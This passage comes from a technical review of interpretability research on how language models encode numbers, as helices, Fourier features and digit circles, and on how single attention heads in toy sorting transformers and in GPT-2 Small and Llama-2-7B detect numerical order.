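A third proposal combines a line with several circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. They took the residual stream after the first layer for each number from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves. It had strong peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers 0 to 99, the direction of greatest variation was also roughly linear in the number. They modelled the vector for a number $a$ as

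$$h_a = C\left[\,a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\right]^{\top}$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix. A line and one circle together trace a helix, and the researchers use the name for the version with four circles too. The angles for three numbers show how it works:

| Number | Line | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 25.2° |
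| 8 | 8 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 28.8° |
| 17 | 17 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 61.2° |

The short-period components separate 7 from 8 sharply but don't separate 7 from 17. The linear component and the longest-period component do separate 7 from 17, though they barely separate 7 from 8.

The evidence that the model uses the helix is stronger than the evidence for the other formats, at least in addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the helix fit for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector, 6.13 for the same number of general-purpose components, and only 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Removing the helix from the vector did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. The fit also worked much better after the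 first layer than on the raw embedding, which suggests that the first layer does much of the processing that prepares a number for use.

The helix did worse than the general-purpose components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so GPT-J may hold structure that the helix leaves out. The researchers also found helices in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Waves in embeddings and in sums

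Number embeddings have periodic structure even before the first layer. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested four probes on the raw embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each assuming a different format: linear, logarithmic, binary, or a set of sine and cosine waves. The wave probe recovered held-out numbers almost perfectly in nearly all the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tried. It scored zero when they shuffled which embedding belonged to which number, so its accuracy didn't come from being flexible enough to fit anything.

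The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern. It still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a language model can evidently do arithmetic without a strong wave pattern in its embeddings.

Numbers in ordinary prose are harder to read. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained wave probes on numbers in texts about medicine, cooking and other subjects. Accuracy was above 80% in most layers of six models, and most of the exceptions were in the first and last layers. In those layers, information about a number is spread over many features that also carry other information about the text, whereas the middle layers concentrate it in a few. Early heads may therefore have a messier signal to read than probes on middle layers suggest. The same kind of probe identified 11 of 12 held-out months and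 6 of 7 held-out days of the week, missing only the first month and the first day.

A model may represent months in a format that a probe can read but use a different one to compute. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" A probe can recover a circle of twelve months at the word "August" in every layer. Rotating halfway around this circle would give the answer, but the model instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

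The researchers located this sum at layer 18 of 32, at the last token of the question. There they trained a pair of probes for each period $T$ on ordinary additions, to predict

$$\sin\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}$$

and found that periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 worked well. When they copied the relevant part of the vector from a question about months into a plain addition prompt, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Moving the vector along the addition probes' directions also changed the answers about months, weekdays and hours, though only when the researchers made the change ten times as strong as the normal signal. Disabling just 28 neurons in that layer's MLP cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%.

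This evidence supports the idea of an index part, because the model must get an 8 from "August" that it can add like any other 8. But it doesn't show what an early head reads, because layer 18 is past the model's midpoint and holds a sum.

### How several formats fit in one vector

These proposals can look like rivals, but one vector has room for all of them. If the line, the circles and the domain part lie along separate directions, a simplified number vector is their sum:

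$$h_a = a\,u + \sum_T \left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\, p_T + \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\, q_T\right) + v_s$$

When the directions $u$, $p_T$, $q_T$ and $v_s$ are perpendicular, a head can read any one component without interference from the others. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the periodic directions of their helix were mostly perpendicular, and Levy and Geva report the same for the digit circles. The helix needs at most nine dimensions, so a head that reads a 64-dimensional subspace could read all of it or only the part that gives the last digit.

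Some of the formats are different descriptions of the same pattern. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit can be written as a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. A sparse autoencoder splits vectors into separate directions, so it returns ten mod-10 features, while a Fourier transform of the same vectors returns waves.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) proves that a linear probe can recover a position on a scale from a few low-frequency waves, much as a Fourier series approximates a straight line, and that the error shrinks as the probe uses more waves. A successful linear probe for size therefore doesn't prove that the model has a separate direction for size.

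The digit circles and the helix make different predictions about the tens. Between 39 and 40, the tens digit jumps by 36° on its circle, whereas a wave with period 100 moves by only 3.6°. A probe could read one approximately from the other, so high probe accuracy is poor evidence for choosing between them. Interventions give better evidence, and they favour the helix in GPT-J's addition. But checking whether a list is in order is a different task, and early heads that do it may well read other components.

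### Why text produces these formats

Why would a model that only predicts text put months on a circle? Karkada and colleagues trace this to how often words appear near each other. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is how often $i$ and $j$ occur close together, they assume that

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j} \approx C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

The tendency of two months to appear together in text depends only on the time between them, so it is the same for March and May as for June and August. Karkada and colleagues checked this pattern in real text for months and historical years, and it held well.

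Simple word-embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of the table of these values. When the words form a cycle and the values depend only on distance, each row of the table is a shifted copy of the row above, so the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves has the largest amplitude, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

A sequence with two ends, such as years or a number line, gives an open curve instead. If the attraction between words fades slowly with distance, the slowest wave rises in an almost straight line from one end to the other, and the faster waves add ripples. The mathematics covers only word embeddings, but the researchers also found the predicted shapes inside large language models.

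When Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence between two months from Wikipedia's statistics, the embeddings still put the months in a circle in the right order. They left out "May", which has other meanings. Other words supply the missing information. For example, "ski" appears near "December" and "beach" near "August". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory from shifts along a sequence to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths from the statistics of musical chords.

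The periods of 2, 5 and 10 in number tokens probably depend on more than the distance between numbers. In the formula that Karkada and colleagues derive, waves with shorter periods are always weaker, so nothing makes a period of 10 stand out. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes these periods partly to how often each number appears in text. The raw counts already have peaks at the same three periods, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

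Fu and colleagues also show that a Fourier peak at period 10 doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can recover a number's last digit. The peak means that the average vectors for the ten last digits differ. If the vectors for numbers with the same last digit vary even more along the same directions, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them. An LSTM had a larger peak than a transformer trained on the same text, but probes for the last digit performed at chance on the LSTM.

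To find out which properties of text make the groups separable, the researchers trained 300-million-parameter transformers on altered versions of the same 10 billion tokens. They scored probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Training text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
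| Only two tokens of context | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those of another text | 28.8 |
| Every number drawn at random by frequency | near 0 |

All six models had the peaks, but whether a number's last digit is usable depends on the words around the number and on other numbers nearby. The training algorithm also mattered, with a more common one lowering the score on unaltered text from 85.4 to 72.1.

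Training on arithmetic can also produce the same features, but only with some tokenizers. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers on nine-digit addition with three-digit tokens, each output token was a sum modulo 1,000, and the models developed clear features for the last digit. When every number fitted in one token, the results varied with the training algorithm and the random seed, and last-digit probes stayed near chance. Addition in base 15 produced periods of 3, 5 and 15, so the numeral system seems to determine the periods.

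### A known value is not a known order

All of these formats encode a number by itself. In Pythia-1.4B, the first MLP's output at 3 is the same in "1 2 3" as in "9 5 3", however accurately a probe may decode the number from it.

A number token's vector after the first MLP doesn't hold the next item in the sequence in a usable form. Gould and colleagues took this vector from GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B and used a trained translator to turn it directly into a prediction. The prediction was the next item less than 1% of the time. More often it was a common continuation, such as "time" after "first".

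In the 7 to 8 billion parameter models in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, probes could read the size of each number several layers before they could read which of two was larger. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, subtracting one size reading from the other ranked them no better than chance, because the readings were too noisy. A probe for the comparison itself did better in later layers, so at least some of these models probably compute the comparison as a separate step.

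*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a similar gap for sums. In a Llama-3.2-1B model fine-tuned on arithmetic, probes could read the last digit of each number but found hardly any trace of the last digit of their sum.

A similar-member head, which responds to any other number, would need only the domain part of each number's vector. A head that responds only to numbers in sequence also needs the index. The last digit of the index would not be enough, because the head would then treat "2 13" like "2 3".

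## How one attention head can put numbers in order

A head relates two numbers through a single dot product between a query computed at one number and a key computed at the other. How the head can use order therefore depends on which facts about a number are in that number's key.

### What the key has to carry

Write $q$ for the number at the current position and $k$ for any number the head could attend to, including $q$ itself. Suppose a key records only the size of its number, so that it equals $k$ times one fixed vector plus another fixed vector. Whatever the query contains, the score is then a straight line in $k$:

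$$s(q,k) = \alpha(q)\,k + \beta(q)$$

The term $\beta(q)$ adds the same amount to every key, so the softmax cancels it and only the slope $\alpha(q)$ matters. The head attends most to the largest number when the slope is positive and to the smallest when it is negative. At the "5" in "1 2 3 4 5", the head can favour the 5 or the 1, but no query can make the score peak at the 4.

Some trained heads work almost exactly like this. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer, one-head transformers without MLPs to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The attention score hardly depended on the query and rose by 1.24 on average when the key number went up by 1. Since $e^{1.24}$ is about 3.4, each number got roughly 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. The OV circuit copied whatever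 the head attended to, and the models were right on 99.92% of lists.

To attend to the predecessor, the head needs one more quantity in the key, such as $k^2$. If the query supplies $2(q-1)$ to multiply $k$ and $-1$ to multiply $k^2$, the score is

$$s(q,k) = 2k(q-1) - k^2 = (q-1)^2 - \bigl(k-(q-1)\bigr)^2$$

which is highest at $k = q-1$ and falls away on both sides. For $q = 5$, the keys 1 to 5 score 7, 12, 15, 16 and 15. After the softmax, the 4 gets 57% of the attention, and the 3 and the 5 get 21% each. Larger weights sharpen the peak: tripling every score gives the 4 a share of 91%. Using $q+1$ in place of $q-1$ would make the head look for the successor.

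The head can't compute $k^2$ from $k$ because $W_K$ is a linear map, so the embedding or an earlier MLP must have already written the square into the residual stream. Other curves would also work. For example, $\log k - k/c$ peaks at $k = c$, so a key containing a number's size and its logarithm would be enough if the query could supply $1/c$.

Periodic features, which researchers have found in the number vectors of several language models, can do the same job. If key and query each hold a point on a circle with period $T$, and $W_Q$ rotates the query back by one step, the dot product is

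$$\cos\frac{2\pi k}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi (q-1)}{T} + \sin\frac{2\pi k}{T}\sin\frac{2\pi (q-1)}{T} = \cos\frac{2\pi\,(k-(q-1))}{T}$$

Some transformers already use this identity for positions in the text. *Momentum Attention* (2026) explains that the dot product of two sinusoidal position codes is a sum of cosines of the distance between the positions.

The table gives the scores for $q = 5$ with each type of key.

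| Key | Size only (slope 1) | Size and square | Circle, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | −0.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 0.81 |
| 14 | 14 | −84 | 1.00 |

With a period-10 wave alone, the head gives 4 and 14 the same score. If it adds equal waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the periods in GPT-J's helix, the scores are 4.00 for 4, 1.12 each for 3 and 5, and 3.81 for 14. This separates 4 well from its neighbours but only slightly from 14, so the head would have to give the period-100 wave more weight.

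A head with the squared score would also respond to whether numbers are in sequence. At the "5" of "4 5", it puts 73% of its attention on the 4. At the "5" of "9 5", the 9 scores −9 and the 5 scores 15, so nearly all the attention stays on the 5. This behavior is close to the definition of a sequence-member detection head, and it requires only one head and one layer.

### Sorting with a single head

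To see what training produces, researchers have trained small transformers to sort. The model reads a shuffled list and a separator, then outputs the numbers in ascending order, one at a time. Each number it outputs becomes the next query, and the model must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than it.

The squared score would fail at sorting. Suppose the list is "3 9 5" and the model has just output 5, so the next output should be 9. A score that peaks at 6 is highest for the 5 and equal for the 3 and the 9. Sorting needs an asymmetric score that is very low for numbers up to and including the query, jumps just above it, and then declines. In these models every number has its own token and embedding, so the QK circuit is a table of the kind Elhage and colleagues describe, and training can give its rows this shape. In a one-layer model without MLPs, that table and the corresponding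 one for the OV circuit contain nearly the whole mechanism.

Bagiński and Kolly found in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* (2023) that the head attended to numbers greater than the current one and gave more weight to the closer ones. This pattern was clearest in models with a single head. In a write-up from a 2023 machine learning bootcamp, Qi and Zhong found the same pattern in the weights of a one-head model that sorted all 3,003 possible sets of ten different numbers from 0 to 14. The head attended almost entirely to keys greater than the query, and tended to give more weight to the smaller of these. The OV circuit then raised the output score of whichever number the head attended to.

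The table had one flaw. A key 6 above the query got less attention than the query itself, even though that key could be the right answer. Only nine of the 3,003 sets contain a gap that wide, so training put little pressure on the model to correct the flaw. The model's loss was highest on one of those nine sets.

"Find something larger" breaks down when numbers repeat, since the number after a 5 may be another 5. Qi and Zhong found a very different solution in a model that could attend in both directions and sorted lists with repeats. For most output positions its head attended almost equally to all the numbers from 0 to 8, whatever the query. The OV circuit did the ordering. If the list is $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$, the score for outputting $x$ at place $p$ (counting from zero) was approximately

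$$f_p(x) = \sum_i \min(0,\, a_i - x) + (p + 0.5)\,x$$

and the correct number maximises this. Take the list "3 10". At place 0 the slope is 0.5 up to $x = 3$ and −0.5 just after it, so the peak is at 3. At place 1 the slope is 1.5, then 0.5 after 3, then −0.5 after 10, so the peak is at 10. The term in $p$ came from extra attention to the marker at the start of the text, which grew with the place. Anyone who looked only at this head's attention to the numbers would conclude that it ignored their order.

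### How two heads divide the range

The most thoroughly studied sorting model has two heads in one layer and no MLP. Callum McDougall published it as a puzzle for interpretability researchers in *Mech Interp Challenge: October* (2023). The solution, *Mech Interp Challenge: November* (2023), explains that both heads attend to the first number larger than the current one and copy it. One head handles roughly 28 to 37, and the other handles most of the rest.

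Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, retrained this model many times to see how the division arises. Their standard lists had ten different numbers from 0 to 50. The model learned to sort in the first hundred or so training steps, while both heads copied overlapping ranges. Later, each head handled its own blocks of numbers. Sorting doesn't require this split. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, an earlier post by the same researchers, reports that a one-head version reached 100% accuracy by about step 100.

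The heads may separate because the divided solution is simpler. Urdshals and Urdshals tracked the local learning coefficient, which estimates a model's complexity from how quickly its loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and found that it fell as the heads separated. The split also appeared, though less cleanly, without weight decay, a common technique that pushes weights towards zero.

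The size of the blocks depended on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted training lists. Suppose the current number is 10 and the list also contains 12 and 15. If the score declines steadily with the key, the scores for 12 and 15 differ by three times the slope. Smaller gaps therefore need a steeper slope to produce the same difference in score, and weights of a given size allow a steeper slope over a shorter range. The results fit this explanation well. As the average gap varied about tenfold, the slope multiplied by the gap stayed nearly constant, and the blocks grew with the gap. The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not alter the slopes directly.

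With the average gap kept at about 5, how much the gaps varied determined whether the heads divided the range. In a model trained on the most uniform lists, one head did nearly all of the sorting. Somewhat more varied lists led to copy suppression, in which both heads attended to the same numbers, but one raised their output scores and the other lowered them. Only the most varied lists made the heads split the range. In a copy-suppressing model, mean ablation of the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss only slightly, so that head made only minor adjustments.

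In models with three or four heads, only two heads still split the range of numbers between them. The extra heads copied or suppressed numbers across the whole range.

### Where the sorting heads fail

In McDougall's model, when three numbers $x < y < z$ are close together, the head at $x$ often attends more to $z$ than to $y$. The model still correctly outputs $y$, because the OV circuit raises the scores of numbers slightly below the attended one and lowers those slightly above it. Attending to $z$ therefore raises the score of $y$ a little, and attending to $y$ lowers the score of $z$.

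Large jumps are harder for the model. Urdshals and Urdshals divided the QK tables into regions and measured the loss in each. The regions responsible for large jumps covered less than 1% of training cases, and their average loss was between 0.30 and 0.62, compared with less than 0.04 elsewhere. In two of these regions, larger keys scored higher when they should have scored lower.

Other sorting models fail on small gaps instead. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with two layers, MLPs and one head per layer to sort 16 numbers. All the models learned the task, but when the researchers removed the second attention layer, some kept perfect accuracy and others dropped to almost zero, even though the models differed only in their starting weights.

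The models that relied on one head spread its attention over about 3.6 numbers at a time, and they couldn't sort a shuffled run of consecutive integers. Such runs are very rare among random lists of 16, but the gaps between numbers shrink as lists get longer, and these models failed on longer lists. In the models that used both heads, each head attended to about 1.5 numbers, and accuracy stayed almost perfect on lists longer than any in training.

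The second head in these models seems to search a narrower range. Gatmiry and colleagues set the current number to 250 and forced the first head to attend to a larger number of their choice. The second head then usually attended most to a number between the two. That number rose with the chosen one, levelling off at around 300. They infer that the first head supplies a rough upper bound. But when the task was to find the smallest number in a list, one-head solutions worked better than two-head ones on longer lists.

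*In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that transformers with fixed weights can approximately sort lists of any length. The models that failed on long lists show that training does not always find such weights, even with perfect accuracy on the training task.

### From sorting models to language models

These results show that a single attention head can compare numbers by value and pick out the next one, and that ordinary training can produce such a head, but not that any head in a language model works this way. A sorting model is trained only to sort random lists, in which each number is one token and the next larger number is always the answer. A language model's heads have many other uses, and its training text rarely requires sorting a list. Lan and colleagues identified head 4.4 of GPT-2 Small from its attention patterns and the effects of ablation, neither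 of which shows what its keys contain.

The sorting models are a reason for caution, because the same task produced heads that work in quite different ways. Heads that look alike can also have different effects. Researchers found copy suppression in GPT-2 before Urdshals and Urdshals saw it in their sorting models, and the attention and output patterns are similar in both. But copy suppression tends to make GPT-2 less confident, while it made the sorting models slightly more confident.

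Sorting a list is a different problem from checking whether it is already sorted. Van Doornmalen, Kozachinskiy and colleagues studied the simplest version of the checking problem in *Transformer Heads Looking for Order* (2026), where a string of 0s and 1s counts as ordered if no 1 comes before a 0. They proved that a one-layer transformer of fixed size with one head can't check this for strings of every length, even with an MLP after the head. They also proved that two heads are enough. One head finds the last 0, the other finds the first 1, and the MLP checks that the 1 comes immediately after the 0.

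Both heads use scores that are linear in position. In a string of length $n$, the first head gives position $i$ the score $in$ if it holds a 0 and $in - n^2$ if it holds a 1. For "0011" the scores are 4, 8, −4 and 0, so the head picks position 2. The second head reverses the sign of every score and picks position 3. The string is ordered because position 3 comes immediately after position 2. For "0101" the first head picks position 3 and the second picks position 2, so the check fails.

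The proof applies only to a single layer and strings of unlimited length. An MLP could memorise the cases for a list as short as "1 2 3".

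## Early heads that pick out numbers in sequence

The best-documented language model heads that respond to numbers in sequence are in GPT-2 Small. Lan and colleagues found that three heads in its first five layers, 0.1, 1.5 and 4.4, matter for continuing a sequence. They propose that 1.5 and 4.4 pick out the members of the sequence, and that later components, mainly heads 7.11 and 9.1 and MLP 9, use the result to predict the next member.

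### Sequences placed among names and objects

The study compares three tasks in which the model continues a sequence of numerals, number words or months. All the numbers are between 1 and 12, so each has a matching month. A typical prompt is "Anna born in 2. Tom born in 3. Mary born in 4. Paul born in 5. Jane born in", which the model should continue with "6". The months version keeps the names but replaces the numbers with "February" to "May".

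In a prompt like "1 2 3 4", every token is a number, so a head that attends to earlier numbers looks the same as one that attends to earlier tokens of any kind. The prompts therefore include names and verbs, which make it easy to see when a head singles out the numbers.

Lan and colleagues filled three templates ("born in" after a name, and "lost in" or "done in" after an object) from lists of 136 names and 100 objects. This gave 1,536 prompts per task but only eight runs of four numbers, from "1 2 3 4" to "8 9 10 11", because the next number could be at most 12. Each run appears in 192 prompts with different names and objects. The researchers dropped any set of names or objects with which GPT-2 Small failed on even one run, so the results cover only prompts that the model completes correctly.

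The spacing is also fixed. Every word is a single token, so each number comes exactly five tokens after the previous one. A head that always looked five positions back would therefore connect each number to the one before it without recognising numbers at all. The researchers kept the spacing regular because they wanted the model to predict the next member with high confidence. Their attention maps rule out a fixed five-token offset for heads 1.5 and 4.4, because such a head would also connect each name to the previous name, and these two don't.

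### How much the model loses without each head

GPT-2 Small has 72 heads in its first six layers, and only seven remained in at least one of the three circuits after pruning. Removing any one of heads 0.5, 4.10, 5.0 and 5.8 lowers performance by less than 6%, while removing any one of the other three lowers it much more. The table shows how much the performance score dropped when the researchers ablated each head, first in the pruned circuit for that task and then in the intact model.

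| Head | Ablated in | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Pruned circuit | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 0.1 | Intact model | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| 1.5 | Pruned circuit | 28% | 19% | – |
| 1.5 | Intact model | 14% | 38% | 13% |
| 4.4 | Pruned circuit | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 4.4 | Intact model | 13% | 52% | 54% |

There is no circuit figure for 1.5 on months because pruning had already removed the head from that circuit.

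For numerals, all three heads matter less in the intact model than in the circuit. Without head 4.4, the intact model keeps 87% of its preference for the next numeral over the last one shown. For number words, however, each head matters more in the intact model. Lan and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 Small has backup paths for numerals, presumably through other heads, but they don't explain the reversal for number words. Because of this reversal, neither set of figures is enough on its own to measure a head's importance.

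The study has no matched-random control for these single-head drops. The pruning partly makes up for this, because it tested the removal of every head in the model. Head 4.4 stands out within layer 4, where ten of the 12 heads were dispensable in all three tasks and removing the other remaining head, 4.10, lowers performance by 5 to 6%.

### Head 0.1 and repeated words

Head 0.1 has some of the largest drops in the table, but it probably has little to do with order. Lan and colleagues saw no sign that it treats sequence members differently from other tokens. Researchers studying the John-and-Mary sentences had earlier labelled it a duplicate-token head, in which tokens attend to earlier copies of themselves. The sequence prompts contain many such copies because "born", "in" and the full stop recur in every clause. Lan and colleagues conclude that 0.1 probably picks up repetition in general.

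The head also belongs to the John-and-Mary circuit, whose task has no sequence in it, and this supports their case. That circuit can't continue a sequence by itself. When the researchers ablated everything outside it, GPT-2 Small gave a higher score to the last member shown than to the next one in all three tasks.

It is less clear that head 0.1 is important because it detects duplicates. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) scored GPT-2 Small's heads on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. In the repeated half, head 0.1 gave 13% of its attention to the earlier copy of each token, the third-highest score in the model but far below head 0.5 (70%) and head 3.0 (66%). Over the whole text, including the first half, where there are no earlier copies, head 0.1 gave 92% of its attention to the current token.

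Heads 0.5 and 3.0 also detect duplicates, but 0.5 is only in the months circuit, where removing it lowers performance by 4%, and 3.0 is in none of the circuits. This suggests that GPT-2 Small doesn't need duplicate detection to continue a sequence, although pruning can discard redundant heads, which could explain some of this result.

Another possibility is that head 0.1 helps the model read the current token. A layer 0 head that attends mostly to its own token mostly adds a transformed copy of that token to the residual stream. Replacing such a head's output with an average over random lists would remove some of the information about which number is present. This would fit the 92% drop on number words, though nobody has tested it directly.

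*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer in GPT-2 Small and listed the ten features most attributable to each head. The top six for 0.1 all concern the word "of", which fits a head that isn't specialised for numbers. The same method identified 0.5 as a duplicate-token head, from nine of its ten features. However, the layer 0 autoencoder reconstructs its layer's output rather poorly, at least on the John-and-Mary sentences, so the result for 0.1 is weak evidence.

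### Head 1.5 connects members of the same type

Lan and colleagues call head 1.5 a similar-member head. At this head, numerals attend to earlier numerals and months attend to earlier months. Unlike a duplicate-token head, it connects different tokens, such as "3" and "5", and doesn't connect the repeated words in the prompts, so a later "born" does not attend to an earlier one. Names don't attend to names, so the head doesn't connect similar words in general.

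The feature-based method gives a similar result. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* labels the head "Succession or pairs related behavior" and marks it as possibly having a single role, whereas about 90% of GPT-2 Small's heads seem to have at least two. The paper warns that ten features are few and that a head can look more specialised than it is. Still, this evidence is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the sequence prompts.

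A head in layer 1 could do this by matching only the domain part of each token's vector, which marks the token as a numeral or a month. It is unclear whether head 1.5 responds only to types that have an order. Names are not a close comparison for months because they are a large, open-ended class. Colours or chess pieces would be better because they are small sets of related words with no fixed order.

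### Head 4.4 and the shuffled numerals

The attention patterns of heads 1.5 and 4.4 look similar when a prompt contains numbers in order. Lan and colleagues found that the two heads differ when a prompt contains both ordered months and shuffled numerals.

| Prompt | Head 1.5 | Head 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Months and numerals both in order | Connects months, connects numerals | Connects months, connects numerals |
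| Months in order, numerals shuffled | Connects months, connects numerals | Connects months only |

The second row is the main evidence that an early head in GPT-2 Small responds to numerical order. Shuffling the numerals doesn't change their token type or spacing, so those can't explain why head 4.4 stops connecting them. The ordered months in the same prompt show that the head is still active. It isn't simply a head for months, because it connects numerals in the first row. The researchers therefore call 4.4 a sequence-member detection head.

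Lan and colleagues don't report the reverse test, with shuffled months, for GPT-2 Small, so head 4.4 could connect months whether or not they are in order. That would be odd, but the possibility matters because the months task depends on 4.4 more than the other tasks do in both parts of the ablation table.

Simpler, better-known roles don't seem to explain head 4.4. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* lists the ten highest-scoring heads for attending to each of four targets: the current token, an earlier copy of it, the previous token, and the token after an earlier copy. Neither 4.4 nor 1.5 is on any of these lists. The tenth head on the list for earlier copies scores just 0.023, so 4.4 must attend very little to earlier copies on random text.

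The strength of head 4.4's attention is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. In this head, number words attend to each other more weakly than numerals do, but ablating it in the intact model causes a drop four times as large for number words as for numerals. In the pruned circuits, the two drops are almost equal. Lan and colleagues nevertheless take the weaker attention as a sign that the head matters more for numerals, and say that their ablations agree.

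### Which kind of order 4.4 might detect

A random list differs from an ordered one in several ways, so head 4.4 could be responding to each number's predecessor, to increasing order, to numbers that are close in value, or to a sequence with no gaps.

The attention maps are averages over many prompts, which could hide how a head behaves on individual prompts. Suppose head 4.4 only connects each number to the number one below it, wherever that is in the list. If the shuffled lists contain different numbers drawn at random from 1 to 12, any given earlier number has a one in twelve chance of being one below a given later number. The head might respond at full strength in those cases, but its average attention to each earlier number would be only about a twelfth of that, and the map would look blank.

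A head that connects each number to any smaller one should be easier to see in a shuffled list, because half of the pairs in a random list ascend. The lack of a visible pattern for shuffled numerals is therefore evidence against a head that simply compares sizes, but it doesn't show whether the head matches neighbouring values or recognises a run.

All four rules in the next table connect the numbers in "2 3 4" but differ on other lists, so testing a few well-chosen lists would narrow down the possible rules.

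| What 4.4 might connect a number to | 2 5 9 | 3 9 4 | 4 3 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number one below it | Nothing | 4 to 3 | Nothing |
| Any smaller number | 5 to 2, 9 to 2 and 5 | 9 to 3, 4 to 3 | Nothing |
| Any number one away from it | Nothing | 4 to 3 | 3 to 4, 2 to 3 |
| Earlier numbers in an unbroken upward count | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Lan and colleagues report attention maps only for ordered and random lists. They also looked briefly for circuits that continue decreasing sequences, and found that these differ from the three main circuits more than they overlap with them. This suggests the model doesn't use a single mechanism for both increasing and decreasing order, though they don't say whether head 4.4 helps continue decreasing sequences.

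Familiarity is another possible explanation. The numbers from 1 to 12 appear in order all over the web, and so do the months, so head 4.4 could have learned individual pairs, such as "2" with "3" and "March" with "April", without representing numerical order. GPT-2 has single tokens for larger numbers, so a researcher could test this by putting a less familiar sequence, such as "347 348 349", in the same templates and comparing the results with a shuffled version. If 4.4 connects the ordered numbers, it is much less plausible that the head only memorised common pairs.

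The drop in performance also doesn't show that the model was using the connections between ordered numbers, because ablation removes everything head 4.4 writes. The head could matter for another reason, such as carrying the value of the latest number. A more direct test would run the ordered prompt with 4.4's attention weights taken from a shuffled prompt. If performance fell about as far as it does under ablation, the attention pattern itself would be responsible.

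### What the weights would have to show

The study doesn't explain how 4.4 recognises order. That would require an account of its weights, and in particular of its QK circuit.

A researcher could collect the residual stream at many numbers just before layer 4 and multiply these vectors by the head's query and key matrices. The dot products of the resulting queries and keys give a table of scores for every pair of numbers. If each row peaks at the number one below the query, the head matches predecessors, and the researcher would then look for what produces the peak. A key that encoded only the number's size could not produce it, so the researcher would look for something like the number's square or a set of waves that vary with the number.

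The scores may also depend on context. The vector at "3" could give a higher score to "2" in "1 2 3" than in "9 2 3", which would mean that head 4.4 uses information about the list from earlier heads. Path patching could then show which heads supply it. Head 1.5 is an obvious candidate, since it is three layers earlier and has already connected the numbers by type. If it does feed 4.4, then 1.5 would find the numbers and 4.4 would check their order.

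Searching for attention that changes with order can also miss heads that help detect order. Van Doornmalen and colleagues use two heads to check whether a string of 0s and 1s is sorted, and both follow the same rule in every string. Unlike head 4.4, which switches off when numerals are shuffled, they stay active when the string is out of order. GPT-2 Small may contain similar early heads, which the shuffled-numerals test would miss.

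### Head 5.25 in Llama-2-7B

Lan and colleagues looked for similar heads in Llama-2-7B. The most important ones they found were heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17. Only 5.25, which they describe as the counterpart of head 4.4, is in an early layer.

Head 5.25's attention pattern connects numerals, number words or months when they are in order, but not when they are out of order. Ablating the head in the pruned circuits lowered performance by 29% for numerals, 21% for number words and 13% for months. These drops are smaller than those for head 4.4, and the researchers lowered their threshold for calling a head important from 20% to 12%, which the drop for months only just exceeds.

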